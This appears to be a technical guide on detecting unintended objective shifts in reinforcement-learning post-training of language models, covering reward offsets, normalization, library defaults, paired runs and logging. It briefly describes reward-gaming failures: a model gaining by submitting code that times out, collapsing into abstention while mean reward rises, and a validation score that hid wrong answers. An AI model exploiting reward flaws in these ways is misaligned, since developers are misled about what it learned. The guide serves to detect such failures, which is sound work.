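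Yue and Vance tried a refusal task, but the judges' mistakes were not concentrated in particular categories, so the experiment could not show whether a blind spot would spread. A direct test would keep the prompts and safety scores fixed, change only the payoff for refusing, and train with and without division. It would also have to count refusals of harmless requests separately for each topic, because the overall rate can stay the same while a model stops answering one kind of question.

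## How to detect an unintended shift

Developers can look for an unintended shift before training by reading the formulas and code, or by recomputing advantages on stored samples. Comparing full training runs takes far more compute. Logging takes little compute but only reveals a problem once training is under way.

### Checking the formulas

A paper check starts from a list of changes that should make no difference, with the terms that would make them matter.

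| Change that should not matter | What breaks the invariance |
|---|---|
| Adding a constant to every reward | Adding it at each token or turn, discounting, uncorrected off-policy samples, rewards that multiply or take a minimum, a payoff set elsewhere in the code |
| Multiplying every reward by a positive number | A KL penalty, an entropy bonus, a second reward, reward clipping |
| Multiplying every reward and β by the same number | Standard-deviation division with the penalty in the loss, an entropy bonus, reward clipping |
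| Lengthening a response without changing its reward | Length normalization, token averaging, a KL penalty summed over tokens |
| Changing the group size | Standard-deviation division, rewards that depend on the group, discarding groups with identical rewards |

Discarding groups belongs on the list even if the code also divides by the standard deviation, because Yang and colleagues prove that the division only rescales the bias that discarding introduces into the advantages. They also prove that this bias can occur with graded rewards.

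*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) gives an exact test of whether two reward functions rank all policies the same way in tasks with many steps. They do if and only if some combination of three operations turns one function into the other. The operations are multiplying by a positive number, potential-based shaping, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward.

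STARC also measures the distance between two reward functions. It converts each one to a standard form that removes the effects of the last two operations, divides that form by its size, and takes half the distance between the results. For a single decision, the standard form can be the reward minus its mean. Suppose a right answer, "I don't know" and a wrong answer earn 1, 0 and −1. Adding 1 to all three gives a distance of 0 from the original rewards. Adding 1 only to the answer checker's scores, which apply to right and wrong answers, changes the rewards to 2, 0 and 0 and gives a distance of 0.26.

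A distance of 0 means the two rewards rank policies in the same order, and a distance of 1 means they rank them in opposite orders. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) gives a distance of about 0.5 for unrelated rewards, but the formula above gives 0.71.

An earlier measure, EPIC, removes only shaping, then converts the correlation ρ between the two rewards into the distance √((1 − ρ)/2). Its variant DARD uses the environment's actual transitions. Skalse and colleagues show that a small EPIC distance does not limit how much reward a developer could lose by optimizing the wrong function, whereas the STARC distance gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss.

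As tests of training code, these measures miss changes in scale, such as doubling the reward, which halves the effective KL strength. STARC's theory also assumes that episodes never end, so one has to model termination with an absorbing state. A per-step offset then counts as a real change unless it continues in that state.

A distance of zero also does not guarantee the same result from a finite run. In the two-armed bandit described earlier, rewards of 2 and 1 are at distance zero from rewards of 1 and 0, but up to 22% of runs with the added offset of 1 settled on the worse arm.

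Standard-deviation division depends on the other responses in the group, so it isn't a change to the reward function and these distances don't apply. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2026), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, instead work backwards from an altered advantage to the reward it implicitly optimizes. With 0/1 rewards, a prompt's expected update has the form w(p)∇p, where p is the success rate, and integrating the weight w over p gives the objective. For standard-deviation division, the result is the arcsine objective. Dividing by the group mean, as in one variant Hou tested, gives w = 1/p in large groups, so the objective is log p, which gives extra weight to hard prompts but not to easy ones.

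### Checking the code

A paper's formulas may not match what its training library does by default. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) audited 50 training and evaluation repositories. It reports that three popular libraries, TRL, verl and OpenRLHF, have different defaults for discarding groups whose rewards are all identical, for averaging the loss over tokens or responses, and for clipping. TRL alone offers five variants of GRPO, so saying a model "was trained with GRPO" doesn't identify the objective.

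Defaults also change between versions. *From RL Papers to Framework Code* (Pan, 2026) traced the histories of seven libraries and found 426 cases where a library added or removed an option or changed its default. TRL made token averaging its default in August 2025, and its default KL coefficient, β, is 0. NVIDIA's NeMo-RL recently changed how it computes the gradient of every nonzero KL penalty, so upgrading the library can change the objective even if the configuration file stays the same.

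Option names are a poor guide too. Each of the four libraries that Pan compares has a different name for the raised upper clipping limit from *DAPO*. The settings for the KL penalty also differ between libraries. Shah and colleagues list the ones that put the plain log-ratio in the reward. In verl, the user sets a switch and chooses an estimator, while in OpenRLHF the user chooses the estimator and leaves the loss penalty off.

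Failed scoring needs a separate check because it can act as an extra reward value. Masters and colleagues found that the Verifiers library gives a response a reward of 0 if the reward function crashes, while TRL marks the reward as missing. One of verl's reward managers also scores timeouts as 0. An offset can then change what a model learns from a timeout. A timeout earns the same as a wrong answer under 0/1 rewards but more than a wrong answer under −1/+1 rewards, so a model that can't solve a programming problem could gain by submitting code that never finishes. If abstaining earns 0, a timeout also earns the same as "I don't know".

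### Comparing advantages on stored samples

You can run the next check without training a policy, by recomputing the advantages under each scheme from stored responses, their rewards and their lengths.

Suppose a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −4, so the model should answer only when it is at least 80% sure. The table shows the weight on each response in a group with one of each.

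| Scheme | Right, 400 tokens | Wrong, 800 tokens | "I don't know", 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No baseline | +1 | −4 | 0 |
| Subtract the group mean | +2 | −3 | +1 |
| Subtract the mean, divide by standard deviation | +0.93 | −1.39 | +0.46 |
| Subtract the mean, divide by length (× 400) | +2 | −1.5 | +20 |
| Add 4 to the checker's scores only, subtract the mean | +3.33 | −1.67 | −1.67 |

Because the abstention is short, length normalization gives it ten times the weight of the right answer. Adding 4 only to the checker's scores, the mistake described in the previous section, makes the abstention's weight negative.

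A difference within one group doesn't prove that the objective has changed. The first two rows differ for every response, yet their expected gradients point in the same direction. A real change in the objective can also go unnoticed in a single group. Dividing by the standard deviation leaves the ratios in this group unchanged, so it looks harmless here.

The developer therefore has to add up the weights over many groups. Suppose ten groups each contain one answer and two abstentions, and six of the ten answers are right. The answers' advantages add up to −6.7 without the division, so training would discourage answering. With the division they add up to +2.8, so training would encourage answering even though only 60% of the answers are right.

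The same totals can be split by difficulty and length. For the Big-Math comparison described earlier, Bay and Yearick also drew smaller groups from the 64 stored results for each problem. In 43% of groups of eight, all the rewards were identical, close to the 44% that the formula pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ predicts. The model always or never solved 11.2% of the problems, so those stored results give no reward gradient at any group size. Bay and Yearick have released code for these calculations.

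To test whether advantages depend on the size of reward gaps, one can shrink the gaps in some groups tenfold and recompute the advantages. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training language models, shows that they don't under GRPO's division by the standard deviation. In a group of 16, a lone success gets an advantage of +3.75 whether it beats the other responses by 1.0 or by 0.1. The recipe therefore drops the division, since its graded rewards are noisy.

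You can also test for a shift by checking the tokens at the start of a response. Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that centered advantages add up to zero, so an opening shared by the whole group should get no net push. With length normalization, the weights in the table add up to +20.5, so training would reinforce any opening the three responses shared.

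Comparing gradient directions takes more compute because each scheme needs its own backward pass. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way. Two valid baselines can give different directions on a small sample, but their cosine similarity should approach 1 as the sample grows. If it levels off below 1, the schemes' average updates point in different directions.

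All these checks describe only the next update from the policy that produced the samples, so they can't show where training will end or how small differences will build up.

### A three-state test for termination bias

Some bugs are easier to find in a tiny task than in a language model. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) introduces a set of such tasks for algorithms that learn from human data. Two of them, EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm−, test for survival and termination bias.

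Both tasks have three states and a limit of ten steps. From the first state, every action leads to the second. From there, the agent can go back to the first state or move to the third, which ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in EarlyTerm+ and −1 in EarlyTerm−. The best policy therefore moves between the first two states until the step limit in EarlyTerm+, and ends the episode as soon as possible in EarlyTerm−.

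An algorithm has to pass both tasks, since one that always prolongs episodes will score perfectly on EarlyTerm+. Freire and colleagues tested three implementations of GAIL, an adversarial imitation-learning method, with 15 seeds each. Two matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ but did worse than random on EarlyTerm−. The third did the reverse. A developer who tested only one task could have concluded that an implementation worked when its bias just happened to suit that task.

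The performance of one method that learns rewards from preferences ranged from random to expert across seeds. The method compared segments of equal length, which all had the same total reward, so the preferences contained no information and the agent followed whatever reward the reward network started with.

The tasks can also test how training code processes a known reward. Reward centering, for example, would change every reward in both tasks to 0, as in the earlier grid example. A similar test for a language model is to give every response the same reward. With group centering, the reward part of the update should then be exactly zero, so any drift in length or refusals must come from another term.

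### Paired training runs

A paired run changes one setting and keeps the starting model, prompts and other settings the same. Three pairs cover most questions about offsets and scale. The table gives the predicted result of each pair when training uses one reward per response, a group-mean baseline and a KL penalty in the loss.

| Change | Without standard-deviation division | With group-level division |
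|---|---|---|
| Add 1 to every reward | No change | No change |
| Double the reward and β | Same objective, gradients twice as large | Penalty twice as strong |
| Double the reward alone | Penalty half as strong | No change |

The last two predictions are reversed under GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation of each group's rewards cancels the change in the reward but not the change in β. Comparing the pairs therefore also shows whether an unnoticed default setting is normalizing the rewards.

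It is best to start by comparing the first gradient with and without the change, because this takes minutes and, unlike comparing trained models, needs no repeated seeds. On the same stored batch, an offset should leave the gradient unchanged apart from rounding, and doubling both the reward and β without the division should exactly double it.

In longer runs, the optimizer can mask the effect of reward scaling. Adam and its variant AdamW divide an average of recent gradients by the square root of an average of their squares, plus a small constant ε. Fontana and colleagues prove that with no KL penalty (β = 0) and a negligible ε, multiplying the reward by a constant doesn't change the updates. If scaling has no effect in such a run, it may still have one in a run with a KL penalty.

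A larger ε in Adam can make the step size sensitive to reward scale again. PyTorch's default is 10⁻⁸, but Fontana and colleagues note that some reinforcement learning code uses 10⁻⁵. If a parameter's gradient is steady at 10⁻⁵, the larger ε halves the step. Doubling the reward then raises the step to two thirds of its full size, which could look like a change in the objective.

Gradient clipping, which shrinks any gradient above a maximum size, can also produce what looks like an unintended shift. Suppose the maximum is 1 and two batches have gradients of size 0.5 and 2. Clipping reduces the second to 1, so the second batch counts twice as much as the first. If the reward doubles, the gradients become 1 and 4, and clipping reduces them to 1 and 1, so both batches count equally. Adam can cancel a change in scale that is the same for all batches, but it can't cancel this change in their relative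 weight.

PPO-style ratio clipping has no effect if the code makes only one update per batch. With several updates, it can hide a change of scale, because the size of a response's advantage stops mattering once its ratio reaches the clipping limit. After that, Adam's momentum keeps moving the model in the same direction. With the usual momentum setting of 0.9 and four updates left, momentum adds about three full steps if no other gradients oppose it.

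It makes sense to run the pair first with one update per batch and no gradient clipping, then with the real settings. If the effect appears only with the real settings, one of these mechanisms probably caused it.

Changing settings one at a time is also important. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes 910 runs with thirteen training setups, and estimates how many successful groups a run needs in each. Runs with both a strong KL penalty and standard-deviation division needed about as many as runs with neither. A developer who switched both on at once could conclude that neither mattered. A control like the random-pay runs in the previous section can show whether learning or the initial payoff causes an effect.

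### How many seeds a difference needs

The number of seeds needed to detect a difference depends on its size relative to the standard deviation between seeds. The table uses the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

| Difference ÷ standard deviation between seeds | Seeds needed in each arm |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64 |
| 1 | 17 |
| 2 | 6 |

In the experiments by Ge and colleagues, the standard deviation between seeds was 0.4 to 1.5 points. If it is 1 point, reliably detecting a 1-point difference takes 34 runs in total, and three seeds per arm are enough only for differences of about 3 points or more. Many comparisons in earlier sections used one to three seeds, so their null results mainly rule out large effects.

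The size of the test set also matters, because at 50% accuracy the standard error is about 8 points with 36 questions and 2 points with 500. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, reports that a ranking of models on 36 samples changed when the test set grew to 500.

Testing both models on the same questions reduces noise, because only the questions on which they disagree contribute to it. Hou considers a 1-point difference meaningful in a paired comparison on 1,319 questions, which is true only if the models rarely disagree. If only one model is right on 15% of questions, the standard error of the difference is about 1.1 points. Pairing also doesn't reduce the variation between training seeds.

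Even a well-powered result may not carry over to a larger model. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) reports that the ranking of training methods reverses between models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Small paired runs are therefore more useful for confirming a mechanism than for choosing settings for a much larger model.

### What to log

Some shifts appear only during training, and averages can hide them.

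| What to log | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Length of right and wrong answers to the same problems | Growth mainly in wrong answers suggests length bias |
| End-of-sequence probability at fixed points in stored responses | A changed tendency to stop, even if the average length has not moved yet |
| Truncation rate and accuracy of finished responses | Whether the model is answering better or just finishing more often |
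| Coverage and forced-answer accuracy | Whether the model has lost knowledge or only stopped using it |
| Refusals of harmless requests, by topic | A topic the model has stopped answering while the overall rate stays the same |
| KL divergence for each prompt | Large drift on a few prompts |

Measuring end-of-sequence probability on stored text matters because the model's own responses change during training, so a change in how often it stops may come from the new text and not from a new tendency to stop. An average KL divergence of 0.5 could mean 0.5 on every prompt, or 10 on one prompt in twenty and zero on the rest.

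Mean reward is the most misleading number to watch alone, since it can rise during the abstention collapse described in the previous section. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −4. A model that answers everything and is right half the time has a mean reward of −1.5. A useful model that answers 40% of questions and is right on 95% of those has a mean of +0.3. A model that answers nothing has a mean of 0, so collapsing from the first model to full abstention produces 83% of the increase in mean reward that reaching the useful model would.

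Reward can also rise while accuracy falls without any abstention, as it did for 1,302 steps in an example Verma describes. In such cases, the guide recommends checking each component of the reward separately and auditing what the model does.

The score used for validation must stay fixed when the training reward changes. When Hou trained a model with a reward only for correct format, the code used the same reward for validation. The reported "accuracy" stayed near 100% throughout the 80 steps, even though the model was getting most problems wrong.

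The loss cannot replace these measurements. Fontana and colleagues warn that, because centered advantages add up to zero, the size of the loss mostly reflects other factors, such as how far the policy has moved since it generated the samples.

Logs should also count scoring crashes and timeouts separately from wrong answers. None of the 50 repositories that Masters and colleagues audited reported the number of failed, errored or skipped runs alongside the headline score.
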